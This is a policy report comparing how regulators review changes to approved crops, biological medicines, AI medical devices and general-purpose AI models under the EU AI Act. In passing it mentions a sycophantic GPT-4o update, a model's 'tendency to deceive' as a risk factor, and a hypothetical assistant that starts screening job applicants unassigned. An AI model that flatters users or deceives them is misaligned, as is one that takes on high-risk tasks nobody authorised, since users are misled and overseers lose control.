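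In 2019 FDA scientists reported that the plasmid had remained in one of the bulls. Alexis Norris, who analyses genetic data at the agency, had been testing unfinished software on the cattle's published genome, according to The Counter's *FDA finds a surprise in gene-edited cattle*. The genome contained the intended edit, but also the plasmid and a second copy of the inserted sequence. Recombinetics had not checked for the plasmid, which included genes for antibiotic resistance.

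Researchers at the University of California, Davis, had bred six calves from the bull. Four inherited the plasmid along with the hornless variant, and two inherited only the variant, according to Alliance for Science's *Genome editing results in animal welfare breakthrough* (2019). UC Davis reports that all six stayed healthy and that FDA guidance for gene-edited livestock kept them and their father out of the food supply. Newer editing methods do not need a plasmid.

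The mistake did no known harm, but it shows a weakness in exemptions that rely on a developer's word. If the law had exempted animals without foreign DNA, much as Canada's guidance does for many edited plants, Recombinetics could have claimed the exemption in good faith. An outsider found the error because the cattle data were public and complete enough to search for something the company had not considered.

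### StarLink maize

StarLink was a maize that Aventis CropScience engineered to make Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills certain insects. Before the crop went on sale, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides made by plants, saw that Cry9C might cause allergies. The protein did not resemble any known allergen in its sequence, but it withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid, as many food allergens do. According to EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008), the agency could not decide whether the protein would cause allergies. In 1998 the agency approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use, but not for human food.

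Farmers planted about 9,000 acres of StarLink maize that year and 350,000 in 2000, when it made up less than half a percent of the country's maize. In September 2000 an outside test found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Pollen had carried the gene into neighbouring fields, and StarLink grain had mixed with other maize during harvest, transport and storage. Food companies recalled more than 300 products.

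The costs came mainly from lost sales. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites an estimate that maize growers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue. Another study found that the episode lowered the price of maize by 6.8% for a year. Sales to Japan fell by more than 20% and sales to South Korea by more than 70%, although larger harvests in Argentina and Brazil were partly responsible.

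EPA had recognized that it was uncertain about the protein, but it wrongly assumed that farmers and grain companies would keep StarLink apart from other yellow maize. They normally mixed maize from many farms after harvest. EPA later stopped approving engineered crops only for animal feed.

After the recall, people began to report allergic reactions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated 51 complaints, 28 of which fitted its definition of a possible allergic reaction (CDC, *Investigation of Human Health Effects*, 2001). It interviewed 24 people and obtained blood from 17 of them. An FDA laboratory tested the blood for IgE antibodies to Cry9C, without knowing which samples came from the people who had complained. For comparison, it also tested 21 samples taken before anyone had grown StarLink, and samples from six people with multiple allergies. None of the samples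 reacted.

This result makes a widespread allergy to Cry9C less likely but does not rule out a rare one. If the protein had caused one in ten of the reactions, there would have been about a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) that none of the 17 people had reacted to it. The researchers also had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C, so they could not confirm that the test would detect such an allergy. The test did detect antibodies in goats immunised with the protein, and antibodies to cats, grass and peanuts in people with those allergies.

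In 2001, EPA's scientific advisers found a "medium likelihood" that Cry9C was a potential allergen, but a low probability of allergy at the amounts then in the American diet. They could not name a level that would certainly be safe. CDC wrote that the difficulty of the investigation showed how important it was to assess a food's potential to cause allergies before it goes on sale.

### LibertyLink 601 rice

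Aventis began field trials of LibertyLink 601, a herbicide-tolerant rice, in December 1998, according to farmdoc, an agricultural information service at the University of Illinois. The company never applied to sell this line, although USDA had approved two nearly identical ones. Bayer later bought Aventis.

In January 2006 Riceland, an American rice company, found traces of engineered DNA in rice. In July, more than seven years after the first trials, Bayer told USDA that an engineered line, LibertyLink 601, was present in Cheniere, a conventional variety. A second engineered line, LibertyLink 604, soon turned up in another conventional variety, Clearfield 131.

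USDA traced the plants to a research station in Louisiana but could not establish how the genes had spread. According to KREI, a South Korean agricultural research institute, the station had grown Cheniere rice 165 to 3,000 feet from rice containing LibertyLink 601 between 1999 and 2001. KREI also reports that nobody had kept samples of the early Cheniere seed, so investigators could not tell when the gene had arrived. USDA took no enforcement action because it lacked evidence, according to SeedQuest.

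FDA saw no danger to health, but Japan banned American long-grain rice, and new testing rules effectively ended sales to the European Union, which had bought up to a tenth of US long-grain exports. GAO cites a Greenpeace estimate that the two LibertyLink releases cost between $741 million and $1.285 billion worldwide. Greenpeace opposes engineered crops, so its estimate may be high, but rice growers suing Bayer were expected to demand a similar amount.

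In November 2006, USDA approved LibertyLink 601 because it resembled a rice already approved. APHIS, USDA's plant-health service, records that opponents objected to an approval after the release. The decision was reasonable given the safety evidence, but it could make developers careless if they expect escaped crops to be approved afterwards.

### Resistant weeds and drifting herbicide

A crop can also do harm when it works as its developer intended. Farmers who grow glyphosate-tolerant crops can spray the weedkiller over a whole field without hurting the crop. Any weed that survives produces seed, and if the farmer sprays the same chemical year after year, its descendants take over. The National Academies' review *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate in many places. Farmers used less herbicide per hectare when they first adopted tolerant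 crops, but the reduction generally did not last.

Insects can similarly evolve resistance to maize and cotton that make Bt proteins, bacterial insecticides such as Cry9C. American regulators expected this and required farmers to plant refuges, areas of ordinary crop where insects without resistance survive and breed with the rare resistant ones. The plants also had to make enough of the protein to kill partly resistant insects. Resistance developed slowly where crops met both requirements. It appeared in places where they did not, and in India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, became widely resistant to two Bt proteins.

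Seed companies responded to glyphosate-resistant weeds partly by developing crops that tolerate other herbicides, such as dicamba, which can evaporate after spraying and drift onto other farms. Monsanto began selling dicamba-tolerant cotton in 2015 and soybeans in 2016, before EPA had approved a less volatile form of dicamba for spraying over the growing plants. Some farmers illegally sprayed older forms. EPA approved new products in late 2016, but in 2017 drifting dicamba injured millions of acres of soybeans that did not tolerate it. Federal courts struck down EPA's approvals in 2020 and again in 2024.

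Studying one plant or its composition would not have predicted either problem, because the damage depended on how farmers sprayed and how many sprayed. Responsibility was also divided between USDA, which reviewed the crop as a possible plant pest, and EPA, which reviewed the herbicide. Once USDA decides that a crop is not a plant pest, the agency has no further control over the crop unless new evidence changes that finding.

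### Detection, tracing and recall

Routine official monitoring did not discover any of the five problems, as the table shows.

| Case | What failed | Who or what revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenape potato | The trigger: no review | An illness | About 2 years from release |
| Texas cytoplasm maize | The assumption about use, and no review | Disease in farmers' fields | 9 years from the discovery of the new fungus to the epidemic |
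| StarLink maize | Confinement, and the assumption about use | An outside test of taco shells | About 2 years from first planting |
| Hornless cattle | The developer's test | An FDA scientist trying out software | About 6 years from the original work |
| LibertyLink 601 rice | Confinement | A rice company's test | About 7 years from the first trials |

GAO found a similar pattern in the six known releases between 2000 and 2008 in which unapproved engineered crops got into food, feed or crops grown for either. Outside testing revealed four of the releases, the developer revealed one, and a USDA inspection revealed one. Only the inspection stopped the material before it was sold. GAO also reported that USDA, EPA and FDA had no coordinated programme for monitoring engineered crops after they went on sale.

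Tests for a particular gene or protein did most to limit the damage. StarLink looks like any other yellow maize, but grain handlers could dip a test strip into a ground sample and detect about one StarLink kernel in 800. They ran more than four million tests on over four billion bushels, and sent loads that tested positive to animal feed or industrial use. Such a test works only if someone knows what to look for and the method is sensitive enough to find it. Dow discovered another unapproved maize, Event 32, in its seed in 2008 and gave USDA a test for it, but the department doubted that the test could detect the low levels expected. *StarLink Corn A Risk Analysis* (2002) recommended requiring valid tests so that officials could monitor crops after sale.

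USDA sampled 57 rice varieties and found the two LibertyLink lines only in Cheniere and Clearfield 131, according to ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* (2007). Tracing the lines to specific varieties let USDA stop farmers from planting Clearfield 131 without halting all rice planting. But USDA lacked the old seed samples, so it could not determine how the genes had escaped or who was at fault. It later considered new record-keeping rules.

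Buy-backs give people a reason to hand over a product they would otherwise lose money on. USDA bought StarLink grain for 25 cents a bushel above the market price, which removed farmers' incentive to hide contaminated grain. Aventis, StarLink's developer, agreed to repay the department.

Even so, the clean-up took years. Nobody sold StarLink seed for planting after 2000, but EPA didn't recommend ending the tests until 2008. EPA (2007) reported that more than 99.99% of the 412 million bushels tested in 2006 were negative. It estimated that the highest daily exposure had fallen from 57 micrograms per person in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. Some of that roughly 8,000-fold drop comes from better data, since EPA's advisers had called the first estimate much too high.

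Regulators were also fortunate that four of the six releases GAO studied involved crops very similar to ones agencies had already reviewed, so officials could quickly say they were safe. They could not have done so for an unfamiliar trait. The exception among the later releases was a maize from the company ProdiGene that made a protein for a pig vaccine. In 2002 USDA ordered 500,000 bushels of soybeans destroyed because some of this maize had mixed with them.

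### What a good safety record can prove

A National Academies committee looked for signs that engineered food had harmed people in its 2016 review. It examined chemical comparisons, feeding studies, and livestock records from before and after engineered feed was introduced. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate much less of it. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism or food allergies that pointed to engineered food. The committee concluded that the evidence did not suggest a higher risk from the engineered foods on sale than from their conventional counterparts. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although it considered resistant weeds a problem for farmers.

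The committee acknowledged several limits to this finding. Feeding studies often used too few animals to detect modest effects, and national trends can hide small or slow ones. Only two kinds of trait, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, were in wide use. USDA's 2026 statement about its plant-pest reviews extends the record by a decade but does little to remove these limits.

The record could be good because reviewers stopped the dangerous products, because few products were dangerous in the first place, or because nobody noticed some of the harm. Suppose that *p* is the share of new products with a serious hidden fault, *s* is the share of those faults that review catches, and *d* is the chance that anyone notices the harm from a fault that review misses. For small values of *p*, the share of approved products known to have caused harm will be about:

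*p* × (1 − *s*) × *d*

If regulators approved 140 products and nobody ever noticed any harm, the share of approved products that cause noticed harm is probably no more than about 2%, since a 2% share would leave only a 6% chance of such a clean record (0.98¹⁴⁰). But many combinations of fault rate, review quality and monitoring would produce a 2% share. Faults might occur in 2% of products with a review that catches none of them, or in 4% with a review that catches half. They might also occur in 4% with a review that catches none and only half the harm noticed. Counting more approvals cannot distinguish these explanations. The calculation also treats the products as independent, but many engineered crops share the same few traits, so 140 approvals provide less evidence than 140 independent products would.

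The value of *d* depends heavily on the kind of harm. A rare, distinctive illness may stand out, as it did with the anaemia medicine Eprex, while a slight rise in a common allergy could go unnoticed for years. The StarLink investigators knew the protein and the date, but still could not give a definite answer.

Evidence from products that failed, for example, could separate the explanations better. The Brazil nut soybean and EPA's refusal to approve StarLink for food show that testing before sale has caught real or plausible hazards. GAO reports that by July 2008 USDA had approved 73 of 113 petitions to release engineered crops from its control. If agencies published why developers withdrew the others, outsiders could tell how many had a safety problem and how many were incomplete or unprofitable.

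Between 2001 and 2004, farmers unknowingly planted up to 37,000 acres of Bt10, an unapproved maize that the company Syngenta had mislabelled, and nobody found any harm. The lack of observed harm is weak evidence that review was unnecessary, because the insecticidal protein in Bt10 was identical to one that EPA had already assessed. USDA exempted at least 99 plants under the SECURE rule, and these could provide a better comparison with reviewed plants if researchers can find out where farmers are growing them.

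Regulators could measure *s* directly by giving reviewers realistic applications that contain deliberate faults. They could also re-examine approved products with newer methods, much as Norris did by accident with the cattle. The National Academies' committee favoured wider use of molecular profiling and wanted agencies to be able to require environmental monitoring after approval. It recommended that regulators choose which plants to review by the novelty of the trait, its potential hazard and people's likely exposure to it, regardless of how the plants were bred.

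The evidence so far suggests that the two common kinds of trait pose little risk to food safety. Billions of farm animals and hundreds of millions of people have eaten these crops without a detectable difference in health, and the crops that escaped review caused no known illness. Review has probably also prevented a few mistakes. This evidence applies much less to unfamiliar traits. In the field, the best sign that regulation can make a difference is that resistance developed more slowly with Bt crops, where farmers had to follow rules designed to delay it, than with glyphosate-tolerant crops. Insects and weeds differ in too many ways for the comparison to be exact, but comparing Bt crops grown with and without refuges and high doses supports the same conclusion.

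## How are changes to an approved biological medicine reviewed?

Crop regulators usually review a new plant once, but drug regulators may review the same medicine many times because companies keep changing how they make it. Companies enlarge their factories, replace ingredients and try to make the product last longer in storage, and any of these changes can alter the medicine itself.

### Why the process matters

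A biological medicine comes from living cells and is usually a large protein. Genetic engineers insert the gene for the protein into cells, often hamster cells, and grow the cells in tanks called bioreactors. The gene determines the order of the protein's building blocks, but the cells also fold the protein and attach sugars to it, and the result varies with the temperature, the nutrients and the size of the tank. Every batch is therefore a mixture of slightly different molecules, with traces of other material from the cells. Much of this variation makes no difference to patients, but some affects how long the medicine stays in the body or whether the immune system attacks it.

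Laboratory tests of the finished product cannot detect every difference of this kind, so regulators also examine the manufacturing process to judge what the tests may have missed. The process trigger in crop law is somewhat different, because there the method used to make a crop determines whether it is regulated.

### Comparing the medicine before and after

The main international guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards. ICH's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), known as Q5E, applies when a manufacturer changes its process and can test the old and new products side by side. The two products must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the medicine to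 be confident that any remaining differences will not harm its safety or efficacy.

The manufacturer works out what the change could affect, including later steps in production, and sets criteria for how similar the old and new versions must be. It then compares their structure, biological activity and purity in the laboratory. Q5E recommends measuring an important property by more than one method, because one technique may detect what another misses. If the change could introduce something that existing tests cannot measure, the manufacturer may need new ones. It should also test the product's stability in storage, because a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme may be noticed only when the medicine slowly breaks down. Equivalence statistics like those used for crops can help with the comparison, but Q5E leaves the choice of methods open.

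The tests a manufacturer runs on every batch before sale are generally not enough to assess a change in the manufacturing process. They measure a small set of properties to confirm routine quality, and the change may affect others.

Q5E describes five possible results:

| Laboratory comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | The manufacturer may treat the two as comparable |
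| Highly similar, with differences that existing knowledge shows to be harmless | The manufacturer may treat the two as comparable |
| Apparently similar, but the tests could miss relevant differences | More laboratory tests, or studies in animals or people |
| Apparently similar, with differences that might cause harm | Studies in animals or people, because more laboratory data are unlikely to settle the question |
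| Not highly similar | The two are not comparable, and Q5E no longer applies |

Studies in people may measure how the body absorbs the medicine, how well it works or whether patients develop antibodies to it. How much evidence the manufacturer needs depends partly on how patients take the medicine. For example, long-term treatment can carry a higher risk of immune reactions, and injections under the skin may cause them more often than injections into a vein.

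ICH also advises manufacturers to check for drift, where a series of individually acceptable changes gradually alters the medicine. The guideline suggests using a full analysis of the material from the main clinical trials as a reference. A fixed reference like this would guard against the long chains of comparison seen with American hip implants.

If the new version of a medicine appears significantly safer or more effective than the old one, the two may not be comparable, although regulators may still accept the new version.

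### Risk tiers and advance agreement

Regulators examine only some changes before a company makes them. ICH's *Technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle management* (2020), known as Q12, recommends sorting changes by risk. The company needs approval before making the riskiest changes, notifies the regulator before or after making moderate-risk ones, and records the least risky in its own quality system, where inspectors can check them.

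To make the boundaries clearer, Q12 uses the term "established conditions" for the legally binding details of how a company makes and tests its medicine. The company must report any change to these details but can change others on its own responsibility. If it understands its process well, it may be able to justify having fewer established conditions.

A company can also agree on a change with the regulator in advance. It submits a protocol that describes the change, its risks, the studies it will run and the results that will count as success. Once the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the studies. If the results meet the criteria, the company can usually make the change under a lighter procedure. Otherwise, it must follow the ordinary one.

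The purpose is to save time. ISPE's *ICH Q12 transformational product life cycle management* reports that worldwide approval of even a simple change could take more than five years. ISPE is an association for pharmaceutical engineers, many of whose employers would benefit from quicker approval. But long delays can also affect patients, because some of the changes awaiting approval are improvements.

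### Eprex and the antibodies

Johnson & Johnson sells Eprex, a brand of epoetin alfa, which is a manufactured version of the hormone erythropoietin. The hormone stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells, and people with failing kidneys produce too little of it. Eprex originally contained albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabiliser. In 1998 the company replaced it with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like substance, and the amino acid glycine. It made the change out of concern that albumin might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, according to *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation*.

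Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the medicine and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red blood cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they became dependent on transfusions.

Doctors reported only three such cases in the first years after epoetin came into use in 1986, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* describes an increase from 1998. More than 90% of the patients had taken Eprex, and almost all had kidney disease and had injected the medicine under the skin. For kidney patients between 1998 and 2003, the same paper gives rates of 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient treated for one year) with Eprex, and 0.06 to 0.2 with Epogen and Procrit, the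 American brands of epoetin alfa. The highest rate for Eprex was more than 20 times the highest rate for the American brands.

The haemodialysis report dates the peak in new cases to 2001, and *Rituximab therapy for pure red cell aplasia due to anti-epoetin antibodies* dates it to 2002. The problem had been growing for three or four years by then, partly because cases were so rare. Even at the highest rate, a clinic treating 200 people with Eprex would expect one case in about 11 years, so only someone who combined reports from many clinics could see the pattern.

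A clinical trial would probably have missed it too. Even at the highest rate of the condition, there is about an 80% chance that none of 500 patients treated for a year would develop it (0.99955⁵⁰⁰). The company would have needed about 6,700 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

*Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes two main explanations that researchers have proposed. One is that polysorbate 80 drew substances out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these substances strengthened the immune response to the hormone. The other is that the new formulation was less stable at high temperatures, so molecules of the hormone may have clumped together, making the immune system more likely to attack them.

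The company began using stoppers coated with a fluorine-based resin, and doctors received new safety guidance. By 2003 new cases had fallen sharply. Because the syringes and how doctors used the medicine changed at around the same time, the decline does not show which explanation is right. The uncoated stoppers are a plausible cause, but heat and injection under the skin may also have contributed.

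Q5E took effect in Europe in 2005, after these cases. It mentions substances leaching from containers and the immune risk of injections under the skin, so a company following it today would have reason to investigate both. But a laboratory comparison of the hormone alone could easily miss an interaction between the new stabiliser and an old stopper, and the rare illness that followed would still be hard to detect before the medicine went on sale.

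### Myozyme and the larger bioreactor

Myozyme (alglucosidase alfa) replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease lack. The disease is inherited and weakens the muscles, including the heart in infants. In April 2006 the FDA approved Myozyme made in a 160-litre bioreactor, while the European regulator approved Myozyme made in a 2,000-litre one, according to BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008).

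Genzyme, the manufacturer, also wanted to sell the larger-scale version in the United States. In 2008 the FDA decided that it was a different product. The agency based this on the structure of the sugars attached to the enzyme, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA calls one Myozyme different from another*. Genzyme therefore had to submit a new application instead of a change to the existing approval.

Genzyme could not make enough Myozyme at the 160-litre scale for everyone. AMDA's *Myozyme 2000 L supply update* (2009) reports that American patients under 18 continued to receive the 160-litre product, while a temporary access programme supplied the 2,000-litre product to others. In November 2009 the FDA again declined to approve the 2,000-litre product for sale, and Genzyme (2009) announced that it would reopen the programme to severely affected adults.

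The FDA approved the larger-scale medicine in 2010 under a separate name, Lumizyme. Controlled trials had not tested it in infants with Pompe disease or in children under eight with the later-onset form, according to Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease*. Genzyme later submitted a comparison of enzyme from 160-litre and 4,000-litre bioreactors. In August 2014 the FDA found the two comparable and extended Lumizyme's approval to all Pompe patients, according to an assessment of the study by EMA, the European medicines regulator.

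In 2008, Genzyme objected that hundreds of patients around the world were already using the 2,000-litre product, according to Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*. Their use of it was evidence against serious, common harm, but could not easily show whether the medicine worked slightly less well than the smaller-scale version. The 2014 finding suggests that the FDA may have been too cautious, but does not prove it, because the agency was then considering a 4,000-litre product and had new clinical data.

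The sugars on Myozyme were easy to measure, but their effect on patients was uncertain. Changing the stabiliser in Eprex had serious effects that nobody had measured. A rule that required new approval only when a medicine's protein differed by more than a set amount could have delayed Myozyme and allowed the new Eprex to be sold without new approval.

### Change control plans for AI medical devices

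The FDA has adapted the idea of advance agreement to medical devices that use AI. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, under which a company can make agreed changes to a device without a new application for each one. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared in August 2025 and replaced an edition from December 2024. Both editions recommend three parts:

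- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the company plans, and how each would affect the device.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the results it must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks.

Suitable changes under the 2024 edition include retraining the model on new data of the same kind, making it work with another brand of scanner, and improving it for a particular group of patients. The plan should contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. FDA will also consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that companies set clear limits on them.

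The law excludes changes that would take a device outside its intended use or, for a device cleared under the 510(k) procedure, end its substantial equivalence to the earlier device. The FDA also generally excludes changes to a device's indications for use, which specify the condition and patients it is meant for, because it finds their effects hard to judge in advance. It may allow a few, such as use with an additional device. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

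If an update fails its agreed tests, the company will usually need a new application before releasing it. A company that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device. The plans also limit drift, because another company claiming that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version the FDA originally authorised. It can use a later version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new application.

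Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures do not show how often companies have used the plans or whether the resulting updates were safe.

The developers of Fibresolve updated the program, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The updated program had to reach the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it rules out). The final test excluded patients whose data the developers had used for training. The developers also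 had to show that the updated program was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

### Devices with one purpose and models with many

The Fibresolve plan was possible because the program has a single stated purpose. The developers and the FDA could agree on what counted as a correct answer, which patients to include in the test and how many errors to accept. If an update improved the program's diagnoses, they had good reason to think it made the device better. The EU's AI Act also provides for planned changes, although it applies to a much wider range of products.

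Generative AI, which produces new text or images, makes such agreement harder even in medicine. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, the risks listed in the paper include uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use and limited knowledge of the underlying models, which often come from other companies. A device maker's plan may not cover a supplier's update to its model. The FDA therefore suggests that monitoring may have to include the supplier's model too, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026).

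The paper also suggests rerunning benchmark tests after a device changes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify what evidence a company needs if the company used another AI model to choose the update. The paper is not yet guidance. It asks 26 questions (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments.

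A general-purpose model's intended uses are too broad to define a complete set of tests. People use the same model to write software, discuss their health and run other programs, and an update may improve one of these uses while making another more dangerous. The purpose of an update also differs. A drug company that enlarges its bioreactor hopes to end up with the same medicine, so it aims for a "highly similar" product. AI developers update general-purpose models largely to make them more capable, so an update that left a model highly similar in every respect would often have failed.

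Advance agreement could still cover part of the problem. A developer could commit to tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and promise not to release any update that exceeds an agreed limit. It could also agree to shorter procedures for narrow changes that don't affect the model or its tools, such as a new screen layout. But the parties can only set limits for dangers they have thought of. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to release any GPT‑4o update that passed its existing launch tests, the sycophantic version of April 2025 would have qualified.

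## Which model updates do AI rules send back for review?

AI laws use process and product triggers too, though legislators seldom call them that. Most of these laws cover a model if its developer trained it with more than a set amount of computation. This is a process trigger because it depends on how the developer made the model. A test of what the model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, is a product trigger. Some AI rules use neither trigger and apply to a company as a whole, whichever model it is training or selling.

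The EU's AI Act considers both what a model can do (product) and how it was made (process). It classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but cannot cite the model's safeguards as evidence. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training computation as "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the most suitable measure for now. The US National Academy of Sciences committee took a similar view of genetic engineering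 in 2002.

These thresholds mainly decide which models the law covers. Other provisions decide whether an update to a covered model needs a new review.

### High-risk systems and planned changes

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or as safety components in products like machines and medical devices. Before selling one, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the law treats the system as new and requires another assessment.

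CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains how this works. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members are regulators and companies.) A modification is substantial if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it does one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements; or
- it changes the purpose for which the supplier had the system assessed.

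General EU guidance on product safety lets a company skip tests on anything the modification leaves alone.

The Act makes an exception for systems that go on learning after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the supplier set them out in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The FDA accepts similar change control plans for medical devices. A supplier that describes its plans broadly at the start will need fewer assessments later, which CERRE calls a strategic choice.

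CERRE's examples show how hard it is to decide which modifications are substantial. Suppose a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. Retraining the tool on the past year's applications may make it slightly better for some demographic groups and worse for others. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist changes the tool's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The supplier may also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one.

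In another example, a hospital uses several linked systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff after the operation. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, as its original plan allowed. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alerts may become less reliable even though nobody has altered the alert system. Neither supplier has clearly made a substantial modification. The new stabiliser in Eprex may have caused harm similarly, by interacting with a rubber stopper that had not changed.

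Companies do not have to follow the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. CERRE wrote in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification.

### The missing baseline

CERRE found that the idea of substantial modification does not apply well to general-purpose systems. The definition depends on comparing a modified system with the one the supplier originally assessed. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended purpose and has usually never been through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline, which food law would call a comparator, for judging an update.

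The problem grows when a developer gives an assistant tools and the ability to plan. A company might give the assistant access to its internal systems, and the assistant might begin filtering job applicants as part of a wider task. Under the Act, a company that gives an AI system a high-risk purpose takes over the supplier's duties. In this case nobody chose the purpose, and CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to such systems.

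CERRE also suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial change, much as drug companies check their medicines for drift. But it wants officials to weigh the extra burden, and it recommends leaving routine updates outside the regime. That recommendation would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The finding about the missing baseline is more reliable because it follows from the wording of the law.

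### The same model or a new one

For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give different answers depending on who makes the change.

When the original developer updates a model, it still counts as the same model. The model's lifecycle starts with the large first training run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards, before and after release. The Commission chose this broad meaning because developers copy, compress and merge models, which makes it hard to tell where one ends and another begins. The product's name doesn't affect whether it counts as the same model. OpenAI's major updates to GPT‑4o would all count as one model, provided that none of them began with a new first training run.

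Updates are still subject to the law. The developer must keep its documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. It must also keep a running total of the computation used to train the model. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train will cross the systemic-risk threshold if later training adds more than 10²⁴, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

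Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. The broad meaning treats an updated model as the same model, with the awkward result that a developer could apparently keep improving an old one until then without losing the extra time.

If another company modifies the model, it may become the provider of a new one, with the legal duties that go with that role. In principle this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice the Commission looks at computation. If the original training took *C* operations and the modification takes *M*, the modifier becomes a provider when:

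*M* > *C* / 3

The Commission expects that much training to change a model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so the same modification could exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

A modifier whose changes cross the threshold has to document only those changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess it.

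Modifiers that cannot find out or estimate *C* use 10²⁵ in its place if the model poses systemic risk and 10²³ if it does not. Oddly, the limit can then depend on what the modifier knows. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier that knows this may use up to 10²⁶ before becoming a provider. One that does not know may use only about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth as much.

Successive modifications can also add up without any of them crossing the threshold. If four companies modify a model in turn, and each uses 30% as much computation as the original training run, together they use more than the original developer did. The Commission could still assess such a case individually, since the guidelines are not binding and describe the threshold as indicative. It admits that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold at present, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

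### Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice

The most detailed rule on updates is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable.

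Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples:

1. A condition that the developer identified in the report as a reason to reconsider has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so. Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are the things a model is in a position to do, for instance because it has access to a tool.
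3. People are using the model, or building it into other products, in materially different ways.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. Better testing methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

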